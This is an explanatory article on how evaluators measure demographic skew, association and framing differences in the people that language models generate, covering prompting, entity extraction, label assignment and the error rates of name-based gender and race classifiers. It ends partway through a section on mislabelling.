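# Measuring demographic bias in the people and entities that language models name

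## What a bias probe measures

A bias probe is a statistical test for a link between the people who appear in a language model's outputs and a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity. Evaluators send the model the same request many times, identify the people in the answers, determine each person's gender or ethnicity, and compare the totals with another distribution. Researchers have run such tests on stories, news articles, product descriptions and job profiles.

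In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked four models to generate a profile of an engineer in the United States. They repeated the request 10,000 times per model, except for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1, which they asked 1,000 times because its interface imposed limits. They did the same for 40 other occupations. Each profile had seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and a biography. Women made up 78% of the engineers that Google's Gemini 2.5 generated, compared with 15% of actual American engineers, according to 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

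The invented engineers are the entities in this probe; in other probes an entity may be a character in a story, an organisation or a place. Gender is the protected attribute, meaning that people restrict or contest unequal treatment based on it. The labour figures are the comparator, the distribution with which the evaluator compares the outputs. The gap of 63 percentage points is a distributional skew, a difference between the shares of groups among the extracted entities and their shares in a stated comparator. The comparator must be stated because the same engineers show a skew of only 28 points against an even split. Skew in one occupation also may not hold in others. Gemini made most of its engineers women, but a regression by van der Linden and colleagues across all 41 occupations put its share of women 7.6 points below the labour figures for a typical occupation.

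Association is statistical dependence between the protected attribute and another feature of the entities, usually their occupation. Suppose a model writes 100 engineers, all men, and 100 nurses, all women. Half of the 200 people are women, so there is no skew relative to an even split, but occupation predicts gender perfectly. If a second model makes 80% of the engineers and 80% of the nurses women, it has a large skew and no association. Real models can have both. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found that the recent models it tested typically made 65% to more than 80% of their characters female but still sorted occupations by gender along stereotypical lines.

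The other feature can also be something other than an occupation, such as pay. The US labour figures show men earning more than women in the same job, with a median gap of $7,592 across the occupations that van der Linden and colleagues could check. Three of their four models had a median gap of zero, so pay was less strongly associated with gender in those models than it is in the American economy.

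A framing difference is a systematic difference in how members of different groups are described once they appear. A model could produce equal numbers of male and female engineers, then fill the men's biographies with bridges and the women's with childcare, and no count of engineers would pick it up. (The 2026 audit collected biographies but left their analysis to later work, so it covers skew and association only.)

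Let $G$ be the protected attribute, $R$ the role, $D$ the description and $q$ the comparator. Skew means that $P(G=g)$ differs from $q(g)$. Association means that $P(G=g \mid R=r)$ changes with the role $r$. A framing difference means that $P(D=d \mid G=g, R=r)$ changes with the group $g$ while the role stays fixed. A framing difference is also an association, between group and description, but it has its own name because it concerns only the people who appear in the text and because measuring it requires tools other than counting.

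### The steps of a probe

Every probe goes through roughly the same seven steps, though authors don't always report them separately.

1. Write the prompt. To measure skew, it has to leave the attribute open. As *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) points out, a prompt that specifies the attribute leaves only the portrayal to audit.
2. Sample the model repeatedly. In the engineer audit each request went out in a fresh context, so that the model could not balance a man in one answer with a woman in the next.
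3. Extract the entities. A form with a name field makes this trivial. A story with a dozen characters needs software that finds the names and works out which pronouns belong to whom.
4. Assign the attribute. Sometimes the output states it; otherwise the evaluator infers it from pronouns, titles or names, and some entities remain unassigned.
5. Compute a statistic, such as the share of women or a measure of how strongly gender depends on occupation.
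6. Compare it with something. For women among chief executives, *Who Should Be Generated?* lists 33.0% from the occupation itself, 49.8% from the resident population and 50.0% from equal categories. A model that produced 40% would be too high by the first and too low by the other two, which is why the choice needs a justification of its own.
7. Interpret the result, which means deciding whether the difference is a fault, and whose problem it is.

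Researchers who study the internals of models also use the word "probe" for a small classifier that they train on a model's activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes text) to see whether some piece of information is present there. A bias probe, in the sense used here, does not examine the model's internals.

Some studies examine both a model's outputs and its internal representations. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) first put different first names into the same 270 biographies for each occupation and recorded how often models guessed the occupation correctly. The models did better when the perceived gender of the name fitted the stereotype of the job. The study then looked for a possible explanation in the models' internal representations of gender. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), which studies children's stories, also treats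 it as an open question whether information about the child that a classifier can decode inside the model controls what the story contains. A network can hold information it doesn't use, so finding gender in the activations doesn't establish what the model will write.

### The harm at issue

The usual explanation of why these counts matter, even though nobody loses a job when Gemini invents a female engineer, rests on a distinction between allocative and representational harms. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) adopted this distinction, which dates from 2017, for its survey of the field, using the term "allocational" for the first kind. An allocative harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between groups, for example by refusing loans to one group or ranking its job applications lower. A representational harm arises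 when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist.

The second kind does not depend on the first. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) recounts an example from a 2017 talk by the researcher Kate Crawford: depicting Black people as inherently more criminal is a harm even if no employer acts on it.

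*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) defines three recurring types of representational harm. Stereotyping occurs when oversimplified beliefs about a group reproduce a harmful social hierarchy. Demeaning casts a group as lower in status and less deserving of respect. Erasing is a failure to recognise people, attributes or artefacts that belong to a group. The interview guide for *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) gives the everyday examples of a model that writes "nurse" for a woman and "doctor" for a man in otherwise identical contexts, and one that lists only men when a user asks for talented soccer players.

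*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) treats these definitions as too loose and rebuilds them around what an utterance does. In its account, a stereotyping statement treats the members of a group as alike and as different from others, and makes the trait, which can be flattering, a mark of really belonging to the group. A demeaning statement lacks that last element. An erasing statement makes a social hierarchy look simpler than it is, as when someone denies that bisexuality is real. More important for measurement, the paper separates a system's behaviour from its effect on the world, and counts only the effect, the entrenchment of a harmful hierarchy, as the harm. A bias probe measures behaviour, so showing harm takes a further argument.

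A bias probe suits some behaviours better than others. A single insult can hurt the person who reads it, and can be recognised from one example. Stereotyping and erasure, as *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) observes, are easier to see in a distribution. No single profile of a Hispanic housekeeper is objectionable, but Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic, and the other three models in the same audit also raised the Hispanic share far above the labour figures, which looks much more like a stereotype. The share of Black workers was about 9 points below those figures on average across occupations and models. White workers lost 31 points, but a loss of 9 points leaves very little of a group that starts at, say, 12%. Van der Linden and colleagues describe the result as near-erasure from many occupations.

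*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) counts both over-exposure and under-exposure of groups among representational harms. Showing a surplus of women in engineering could therefore be a harm, but a reader could also take it as aspirational. Van der Linden and colleagues accept, rightly it seems, that deviation from the labour figures cannot by itself establish harm.

A probe of this kind is even less informative about allocation. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocative harms as part of their motivation, and four had a technique for measuring or reducing them. Many of the others cited unfair hiring as a downstream harm but measured something else. Fairness measures still focus on the model. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems live up to ethical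 principles. Of those for fairness, 87.5% assessed the model or its output, with little documentation of how the scores relate to harm that users experience.

### Where the method came from

The first widely known tests examined word embeddings. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which an algorithm derives from the contexts where the word occurs, so that words with similar uses end up close together. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) measured those distances with the Word Embedding Association Test, modelled on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair two concepts. In an embedding trained on web text, the test found a range of known human biases, from harmless ones about insects and flowers to ones about race and gender. Some of the associations were accurate, such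 as those that matched the actual distribution of men and women across careers. These results all measure association in the sense above. They cannot show who appears in a text or how it portrays them, because an embedding has no entities to count.

A 2015 audit of image search measured both who appeared in the results and how they were portrayed, using nearly the whole design of a modern bias probe. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson) collected the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations, paid crowd workers to label the gender of the people in them, and compared the 45 occupations that survived its filters with Bureau of Labor Statistics data. Women were underrepresented, so that an occupation with 50% women would have about 45% women in its images. There was weaker evidence that the images exaggerated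 each occupation's gender imbalance (the statistical model with exaggeration fitted better at p = 0.06). Raters also judged people of the majority gender in an occupation to look more professional and competent, and many of the female construction workers were sexualised caricatures.

Kay and colleagues also tested for an effect on viewers, which few probes do. People estimated the share of women in an occupation, and two weeks later saw search results with an altered gender balance and estimated again. The altered results accounted for about 7% of the second estimate. This effect of outputs on beliefs is small and very short-term, but it was at least measured.

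Lucy and Bamman (2021) shifted the focus to generated text in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*. They took sentences about main characters from 402 contemporary works of fiction, kept only those without gendered pronouns, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 continue each one five times. The stories, like the books, contained more masculine than feminine characters. Feminine characters appeared more often with family, emotions and body parts, and masculine characters with politics, war, sports and crime. Because differences in the opening sentences could have explained this pattern, Lucy and Bamman also compared stories that began with the same sentence but in which GPT-3 had given the character different genders. The pattern remained, but the gaps were smaller. For the family topic, the difference in probability fell from 0.014 to 0.007. According to *Neutrality Bites* (2026),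 stories have since become common material for audits of social bias, even among researchers with no particular interest in fiction.

### Why open-ended text needs its own measures

One of those repeated openings concerns a character named Douloti. GPT-3 wrote "he" in one continuation and "she" in another. Neither is a mistake, and this separates open-ended generation from most of the tasks on which researchers had previously measured bias. When a model predicts a person's occupation from a biography, that person has a real occupation, so an evaluator can count right and wrong answers and see whether the errors fall more heavily on one group. An invented engineer has no gender until the model supplies one, so the model's choice can't be wrong and an error rate has no meaning.

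A bias probe measures a pattern over many outputs, which small samples hide. If a model matched the American labour figures exactly, any given engineer it named would have a 15% chance of being a woman. Ten profiles from it would all be men about one time in five ($0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$), so an evaluator who stopped there could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model leaves women out. Fifty profiles would all be men only about three times in 10,000, so a run of fifty men would be real evidence that the model's share of women is below 15%.

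Repeating a prompt also exposes patterns that a single answer cannot. Van der Linden and colleagues found that, in the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender. Each of those people is plausible alone, but together they look nothing like a workforce.

*Once Upon a Bias* cites work from 2025 that compared standard bias metrics with metrics for longer, realistic tasks, including bedtime stories, and found no significant correlation between the two. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on the standard tests to learn about the people in a model's stories. They have to generate the stories, which makes the wording of the request part of the measurement.

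## Prompting the model and extracting the entities

### Leaving the attribute open or asking for it

An evaluator who wants to know which gender a model gives to engineers can request a story about an engineer and note the character's gender, or can require the story to state it. *Who Should Be Generated?* used both kinds of prompt on six recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The implicit prompt asked for a short text about one character with a given job in a given country, and mentioned no demographic attribute. The joint elicitation prompt also required the text to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and to repeat all four in labelled lines at the end. Neither prompt suggested particular values or mentioned diversity.

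Implicit prompts estimate the spontaneous composition, which is each group's share of the characters whose attribute the model mentions without being asked. Prompts that require the attribute estimate the elicited composition, which is each group's share when the model must state the attribute for every character. Suppose a model writes 90 Christian characters and 10 Muslim ones, and mentions religion for all the Muslims but only 9 of the Christians. The spontaneous composition is 53% Muslim (10 of 19). If the prompt had required every character's religion, and this had changed nothing else, the elicited composition would have been 10% Muslim.

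In practice the prompt does change something else. *Who Should Be Generated?* tested this with 6,480 new profiles of nurses, engineers and chief executives in four countries. Some prompts left every attribute open, while others required one or all four. Women's share of the characters was as follows:

| Model | Gender not mentioned | Only gender required | All four attributes required |
|---|---|---|---|
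| GPT-5.6 | 88.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 47.8% | 67.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.1% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.8% | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 56.7% | 78.9% | 86.1% |

No single correction converts one column into another. Requiring the model to state the gender cut women's share by 31 points for Gemini but raised it by 22 for Qwen. Part of Qwen's change may have nothing to do with the prompt, because its requests went through two providers in uneven proportions, while Gemini's all went through one. The engineers that van der Linden and colleagues collected came from a form with a gender field, so Gemini's 78% women comes from a prompt that asked for gender. People who simply ask for a story about an engineer may see a different share.

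The implicit prompt is the natural choice for learning what ordinary users see. It usually works for gender, because English prose can hardly avoid pronouns, but it yields almost nothing for other attributes. For all six models, none of the 30 texts in the typical combination of job, country and format contained a usable statement of the character's race, religion or sexual orientation. Evaluators who want numbers on religion therefore have to ask the model to state it, and their results describe what models write when asked.

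The language of the prompt also affects the results. In a preliminary trial with one DeepSeek model, women made up 68% of the characters from English prompts and 43% of those from matched Chinese prompts. Both this study and the engineer audit used one fixed wording per condition, which keeps the models comparable but limits the findings to that wording.

### Structured fields

When the model fills in a form, as in the engineer audit, the evaluator has little to extract. The prompt asks for the answer in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read directly. Of the more than 1.5 million profiles that van der Linden and colleagues gathered, fewer than 1% were malformed, and they discarded those and asked again. Discarding so few is harmless, because even if every discarded profile had described a woman, women's share would be off by only about one percentage point. If 10%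 were malformed, it could be off by ten points, and the evaluator would have to check whether some groups break the format more often.

A field could also disagree with the text beside it, but this seems to be rare. In nearly 26,000 joint-elicitation texts, *Who Should Be Generated?* found only 102 labels in the closing lines that the prose did not support.

The main limitation of a form with a gender field is that it always elicits gender. It also doesn't help with the stories, news articles and product descriptions that people request, where researchers have to extract the names from running text.

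### Software that tags names

Named entity recognition is the standard tool for extracting entities from a model's output. It tags each name in the text as a person, place, organisation or other type. A bias probe keeps only the names tagged as people, so a person with the wrong tag isn't counted.

Early tests found that taggers failed to recognise names from some groups more often than others. In *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019) put names from American baby-name records from 1880 to 2018 into simple sentences, such as "Charlotte is a person", and ran five widely used taggers on them. The taggers failed to recognise women's names as people more often than men's, and weighting the names by popularity did not remove the gap. One tagger, Flair, labelled Charlotte as a place, although 12,940 American girls were given that name in 2018. It also labelled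 Sofia, Victoria, Madison and the boys' name Jordan as places.

Updates did not reliably help. A new version of the CoreNLP tagger found more names than the old one but gave many of them the wrong type. For example, it tagged the name June as a date, while the old version had not tagged it at all. The training data may be part of the explanation. Women's names made up 62% of the distinct names in the American records, but only 42% of those that appeared in two standard training sets.

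In *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Mishra, He and Belli (2020) also compared names by race and ethnicity. They inserted 123 first names from eight demographic groups into the same sentences, so that only the name could explain a difference. CoreNLP recognised 97.2% of the White women's names and 79.4% of the Black women's. With a tagger that used ELMo, which represents a word using its letters and context, the figures were 91.2% and 89.4%.

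For most purposes, evaluators now tend to use a language model instead of those taggers, but the newer extractors still miss unusual names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, organisation, mineral, syndrome or bacterium, using short, deliberately ambiguous passages. GPT-5 recognised 97.4% of common American first names but 72% of the ambiguous ones, while GPT-5-mini recognised 99.6% and 86%. A larger Flair model, representing the older technology, recognised 83% of the ambiguous names, more than GPT-5. These figures describe a worst case, since the passages were hard for people too, and volunteers classified only about two thirds of the ambiguous names as human. The results aren't broken down by gender or ethnicity, but the worry is that names from outside the English-speaking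 mainstream, such as the Brazilian Albanir, are more likely to look like the name of something else.

Two other recent tests reached different results. Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, inserted Asian and Western entities into the same passages in nine Asian languages and asked four open-weight models to pick them out. In several languages, accuracy depended heavily on which culture the entity came from. Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, compared extractors on place names in 467 English-language documents about humanitarian crises. The language models were more accurate than older taggers and performed more evenly across regions. However, annotators had corrected the answer key partly by reviewing GPT-4o's output, which may have inflated the language models' scores.

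The type of mistake has changed less than one might expect. According to *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), language models' most common error at this task is finding a name but assigning it the wrong type, as in the Charlotte example (38.2% of their errors). None of these tests measures how often a current model finds men's and women's names in fiction written by another model, so an evaluator who needs that number has to measure it.

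### What unequal recall does to the count

Recall is the share of people in the texts whom the extractor finds. Suppose a model's stories contain 100 women and 100 men, and the extractor has a recall of 0.80 for women and 0.95 for men. It returns 80 women and 95 men, so the evaluator reports that women make up 80/175, or 45.7%, of the characters. The stories were evenly split, so all of the apparent skew comes from the extractor.

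In general, if women's true share is $p$ and the recalls are $r_w$ and $r_m$, the apparent share is

$$\hat p = \frac{p\,r_w}{p\,r_w + (1-p)\,r_m}.$$

Only the ratio of the recalls affects the measured shares. An extractor that misses half of the people in every group loses data but doesn't change the shares. One with excellent recall for men and good recall for women will understate the share of women. The gap in the example is realistic for extractors in 2020. With CoreNLP's recall for the two groups of names, a collection with equal numbers of Black and White women would appear to be 45.0% Black.

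This error is more misleading in a bigger sample. With 175 extracted people, 45.7% is about 1.1 standard errors below one half, and an evaluator would probably attribute the gap to chance. With 17,500 people, it is more than 11 standard errors below, which looks like overwhelming evidence of bias in the model.

Unequal recall distorts the association between gender and occupation less. If a model names 80 male and 20 female engineers, and 20 male and 80 female nurses, an extractor with the same recall rates (95% for men and 80% for women) returns 76 male engineers and 19 male nurses, still four to one, and 16 female engineers and 64 female nurses, still one to four. These ratios are preserved provided that recall for each gender is the same in both jobs.

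Researchers can correct for unequal recall by annotating a sample of the texts by hand, estimating recall separately for each group, and dividing each group's count by its recall. For example, 80 names found at 80% recall and 95 found at 95% recall both give an estimate of 100 ($80/0.80 = 95/0.95 = 100$). This assumes that the extractor doesn't report people who aren't in the text, which small models sometimes do. In tests by Pham and colleagues, about 4.5% of the human names that Llama 3.1 8B reported in the ambiguous passages matched no real name in the text, and many were invented.

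### A second model that reads the text

Besides tagging names, a language model can read a whole story and report who the protagonist is and what the text reveals about that person. However, it may fill in details that the text leaves out.

In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 640 short texts to rewrite in a different style. Where the original used a gendered pronoun, the models changed the person's gender in under 5% of cases. Where it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added "he" or "she", following any gender stereotype attached to the job or name. One rewrite called a social worker of unstated gender a "nice lady", and another made Eli Thompson, who had cooked dinner for "the husband", a woman. The study tested rewriting rather than extraction, but an extractor with the same tendency would report stereotypes that the texts do not contain.

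*Who Should Be Generated?* tried to prevent unsupported labels with an evidence-constrained extractor, a DeepSeek model with strict instructions. For every label it assigns, the extractor must quote the exact text that supports it, and that text must concern the protagonist. Names, occupations, nationality, clothing, food and holidays do not count as evidence. Pronouns and words like "mother" count for gender, while race and religion need an explicit statement. A sentence in which Maya leads an engineering review therefore leaves Maya's gender unspecified. If the protagonist, Lin, interviews Omar, and Omar mentions being Buddhist, Lin's religion also stays unspecified. A program then checks the format and the evidence, and rejects records that fail. Of 51,840 records, 46 still failed after retries, and the study kept them as failures instead of guessing their labels.

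Under the loosest rule, the extractor may infer sexual orientation from the protagonist's gender and partner when the text doesn't state it explicitly. A woman with a wife is therefore labeled a lesbian, although she could equally be bisexual. The rule produced 748 labels in the implicit texts but only 25 in the joint-elicitation texts, where the model had usually stated the orientation.

To validate the extractor, one of the study's authors annotated 432 texts without seeing its output. Average precision was 0.905, so roughly nine in ten of its labels were correct, and average recall was 0.945. These are good figures for this task, but there was no second annotator. A more important limitation for measuring bias is that recall could be 0.99 for one group and 0.90 for another and still average 0.945. The study also simulated errors in up to 20% of the labels and found that its main results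 stayed about the same size, but it did not simulate error rates that differed between groups.

### The mapped-output rate

A strict extractor leaves some outputs without a label. The mapped-output rate is the share of outputs in which the attribute could be determined at all. If $\tilde A$ is the extracted value and $\bot$ stands for "no usable value", then

$$\rho = P(\tilde A \neq \bot), \qquad q(a) = P(\tilde A = a \mid \tilde A \neq \bot),$$

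where $\rho$ is the mapped-output rate and $q(a)$ is the share of group $a$ among the mapped outputs. Most published percentages are values of $q$. They need $\rho$ beside them, because two models can have the same $q$ when one reveals the attribute in every text and the other in one text out of ten. (The divergence scores in *Who Should Be Generated?* depend on $q$ alone, so they would rate two such models equally.)

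Suppose a model writes 100 stories, and the extractor finds 60 women, 20 men and 20 protagonists whose gender it cannot identify. Then $\rho = 0.80$ and $q$ is 75% women. If the extractor overlooked evidence of gender in the last 20 stories, the true share of women is between 60% and 80%, depending on those protagonists' genders. If those stories don't give a gender, the complete result is 60 women, 20 men and 20 unstated.

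A third possibility is that the text states a value that fits none of the evaluator's categories. Under joint elicitation, Claude Sonnet 5 had a mapped-output rate of 71.3% for race and ethnicity. The remaining 28.7% were all explicit descriptions that did not fit the relevant country's census categories. Claude had answered every time, but a reader who saw only the 71.3% might conclude that it had sometimes failed to answer.

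### Refusals

A model may also refuse to answer. The experiment behind the table above produced no refusals, so requests for fictional characters seem fairly unlikely to trigger them. Extractors are more likely to refuse, particularly when asked to classify people by race.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify North Carolina voters by race from their names, and it labelled only about half of them. Explicit refusals accounted for 21 percentage points of the shortfall, and answers of "Unknown" for most of the rest. The "Unknown" answers fell disproportionately on older Black voters, so they biased the sample as well as shrinking it. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but with Haiku's labels the difference was about ten years. Wrong labels and missing voters both contributed to this error.

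Pipal and colleagues tried four versions of the instruction, and every version that lowered Haiku's refusal rate also lowered its accuracy on the names it did label, so asking more insistently is not an obvious solution to refusals. It is better to record refusals separately from "Unknown" answers and malformed outputs, and to report how often each occurs for each prompt. Evaluators lose this information if they repeat a request until they get an answer and record only that answer.

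### Several characters and repeated names

*Who Should Be Generated?* was designed to request a single focal character and ignore everyone else, so it avoided having to choose between counting characters and counting mentions. Most fiction has several characters, which forces the evaluator to choose. If a story names its heroine 12 times and three men twice each, women make up 67% of the mentions but 25% of the characters. Both figures are correct, but the first measures attention and the second measures presence in the story.

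Counting characters requires coreference resolution, which means working out that "Dr Chen", "Mei" and "she" are the same person. If this fails, Mei may be counted two or three times. Characters from the same story are also not independent observations. A model that writes a Nigerian doctor will probably give her a Nigerian family, so a hundred characters from ten stories provide less information than a hundred characters from a hundred stories.

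Repeated names also cause a problem when the evaluator needs to know where each person appears in the text, for instance to collect the adjectives around them. Language models usually return a list of names without their positions. Cafferata and colleagues give the example of a convoy that leaves Goma, passes through Bukavu and Kigali, and returns to Goma. If the model lists "Goma, Goma, Bukavu, Kigali", a program that matches each item to its next occurrence will match the second "Goma" to the end of the sentence and miss the two towns in between. They instead search for the assignment that keeps the list's order and places as many names as possible, which may mean skipping one. Another option is to have the model copy out the text with markers around each name, but models copy long passages unreliably, so this works only on short pieces of text.

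Duplicates across outputs, by contrast, should stay in the data. If a model gives the same female engineer in 80 of 100 answers, removing the repeats would hide how narrow the outputs are. The choice is less clear for lists of real people. Suppose 100 lists of great physicists all include the same woman, and the only other names are 20 men who each appear in 20 lists. Women then account for 20% of the appearances but less than 5% of the distinct people, so researchers have to decide which of the two to count before they look at the results.

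## Assigning gender, ethnicity and other attributes

After listing the people, the evaluator labels each one with the attribute the probe concerns, such as gender or ethnicity. The label can come from the person's own report, an explicit statement in the text, the pronouns and titles used for the person, or the person's name.

### Four sources of labels

Self-report is the best source of identity data, but as *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* (2026) points out, researchers can't collect it for very large datasets. When a model names real people, an evaluator could ask them, though most won't answer. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, surveyed computer science faculty at American universities and got a response rate of 15%. They labelled all 5,670 people in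 their dataset, using names where the name gave a confident answer and students' impressions of photographs where it didn't. These labels matched the self-reports of 98% of respondents for gender and 92% for race, though these figures may be slightly high because the same respondents helped Barnes and colleagues choose the settings. Neither self-reports nor photographs are available for characters that a model invents.

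For an invented character, an explicit statement of an attribute is the closest thing to a self-report. If a model writes that Amina is Muslim, no other fact about her could make this wrong. However, models rarely state race or religion unless the prompt requires it.

Pronouns and honorifics such as "Mrs" are far more common, but they reveal only gender. Guessing a person's gender or ethnicity from their name, called name-based inference, is much less reliable than the other three methods. It is tempting when the text contains no other evidence, because names are almost as common as pronouns and honorifics and seem to reveal much more, including ethnicity and sometimes religion or, in parts of South India, caste.

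### Counting pronouns and honorifics

Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, asked three models for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations without mentioning gender. They then labelled each text with a short algorithm:

1. Put the text in lower case and check whether it contains "non-binary", "nonbinary" or "they/them".
2. Count the female words: "she", "her", "hers", "herself", "female" and "Mrs", plus one if "Ms." appears.
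3. Count the male words: "he", "his", "him", "himself", "male" and "Mr".
4. Count the neutral words: "they" and "their".
5. If the text contains one of the non-binary terms, and the neutral count is larger than the male and female counts together, label the person non-binary.
6. Otherwise, label the person male if the male count is larger than the female count. If a non-binary term is present, the male count must be larger than the female and neutral counts together.
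7. Apply the same rule for female, with the two genders swapped.
8. If none of these conditions holds, leave the text without a label and drop it from the analysis.

The algorithm counts every pronoun in the text, whoever it refers to. It labels a biography with 12 female words about a nurse and three male words about her husband as female, but it could label a short biography of a woman as male if the text dwells on her father. It would label a woman who runs a workshop for non-binary teenagers as non-binary if her biography had six female words, no male ones and seven uses of "they" and "their". A character whom the model calls "they" throughout gets no label unless one of the three terms in step 1 appears. Such cases are probably rare in profiles of a single person but would be common in stories with several characters, where the evaluator would first have to work out which pronoun refers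 to whom.

Mickel and colleagues report an accuracy above 99.6% for each of the three genders. They measured it on texts whose prompts specified the gender, for instance by asking for a nurse "who is a woman", which practically guarantees plenty of matching pronouns. The texts they wanted to study came from prompts that left gender open. The algorithm labeled 80.5% of these texts from GPT-3.5, 94.3% from GPT-4o-mini and 98.2% from Llama 3.1 70B, but we can't infer from the 99.6% how many of these labels were right.

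The missing fifth of GPT-3.5's texts also makes it harder to compare models, because part of an apparent difference between them could come from how often each one uses gendered pronouns.

### How name classifiers work

The simplest name classifier is a lookup table. If 95 of every 100 recorded people with a first name are women, the tool returns "female" with a probability of 0.95. If the name isn't in the table, it returns nothing. The R package "gender" takes its frequencies from American Social Security records, while the commercial service genderize.io combines records from many countries.

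Tools for race usually start from the surname, because the US census publishes the racial breakdown of common surnames. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), adds the person's address. For race $r$, surname $s$ and neighbourhood $g$,

$$P(r \mid s, g) \propto P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r).$$

Suppose 60% of the people with a surname are White and 40% are Black, and a neighbourhood is home to one in 100,000 of the country's White residents and four in 100,000 of its Black residents. The weights are $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ for White and $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$ for Black, so a resident with that surname has a 73% chance of being Black ($1.6/2.2$). The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

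A third family of tools uses neural networks trained on voter files to infer demographic attributes from the sequence of letters in a name. These tools can guess even for names that were not in their training data. Language models can do this too, and an evaluator only needs to prompt them.

The results of all these tools depend on the population their data comes from. Mortgage applications are a common source of data linking first names to race. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2022) found that they over-represent White people and under-represent Black and Hispanic people compared with the census, and reweighted each group to compensate.

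Invented characters rarely have an address, so the evaluator is left with the weakest version of the standard method, which uses surnames alone. Pipal and colleagues tested the method on 17,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their race. It classified 74.1% of them correctly with surnames and census tracts, and 63.5% with surnames alone. For Black voters, accuracy fell much further, from 62.8% to 16.7%, and the surname-only version labelled 82% of them as White. A bias probe that used this version would report very few Black Americans in a model's output, almost regardless of what the model wrote. Tools that use the full name do better, but pyethnicity, the most accurate single tool over the whole sample, still labelled only 64.1% of Black voters correctly.

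### Error rates by group

Error rates vary widely between tools and groups. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian et al., 2024) cites a survey of nearly 20,000 authors of social science articles who reported their own gender and race. The tools' overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, and reached 100% for some subgroups. Tools that assign race misclassified Filipino, Black, and Middle Eastern and North African authors 55–75% of the time, but White, Chinese and Korean authors less than 10% of the time.

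The good result for Chinese authors does not extend to gender. Pipal and colleagues report that even the best tool misgendered 43% of Chinese women in the same survey. The surname Zhang is strong evidence of Chinese ancestry, but a Chinese first name written in Latin letters may not indicate gender. The tools also misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, and misgendered all 139 non-binary respondents.

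A newer test, *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026), used the names of 11,999 marathon finishers of 137 nationalities, half of them women. The race organisers had published the runners' self-reported gender. The results below are for names without country information, and the regional error rates include names that a tool left unlabelled.

| Tool | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women | Error rate, Asia | Error rate, Europe |
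|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 5.1% | 4.5% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| Gender API | 12.1% | 4.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| genderize.io | 9.4% | 6.3% | 17.3% | 2.4% |

NamSor's error rate was 23.3% for Chinese runners. Sebo and colleagues say this is likely because many Chinese given names are gender-neutral, and because names written with different Chinese characters, some given mostly to girls and others mostly to boys, can have the same romanised spelling.

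Better software can't recover gender information that is lost when a name is romanised. Pipal and colleagues drew 10,000 romanised Chinese given names from a dataset of about 30 million shareholders, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. A classifier that assigned every name its majority gender would still have misclassified about a fifth of the bearers, because so many of these names belong to both men and women.

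Human readers face the same limit. In one experiment in *The Legibility Gap* (Wang, Cervantez and colleagues, 2026), participants from four countries picked scholars for an advertising campaign from a list of names in Latin letters. Some then learned what percentage of their picks were women before choosing one more. Among Chinese and South Korean participants, this feedback raised the proportion who chose a Western woman from 7.8% to 17.7%, but the proportion who chose an East Asian woman barely changed, from 8.1% to 9.0%. Using annotators from the same region as the names may therefore not solve the problem.

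Wang and colleagues also looked at papers whose authors publish the estimated gender balance of their reference lists. These papers cited more names that software could identify as female than similar papers did (30.8% against 23.8%), but fewer names whose gender it couldn't determine, and fewer Chinese names. Similarly, if a new version of a model replaced Chinese fictional characters with American ones and kept the same number of women, a bias probe would probably count more recognisably female names.

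### What wrong labels do to the result

Let $p$ be the true share of women, $s_w$ the proportion of women whom the tool labels correctly and $s_m$ the same proportion for men. The people whom the tool labels as women are the women it gets right plus the men it gets wrong:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p\,s_w + (1-p)(1-s_m).$$

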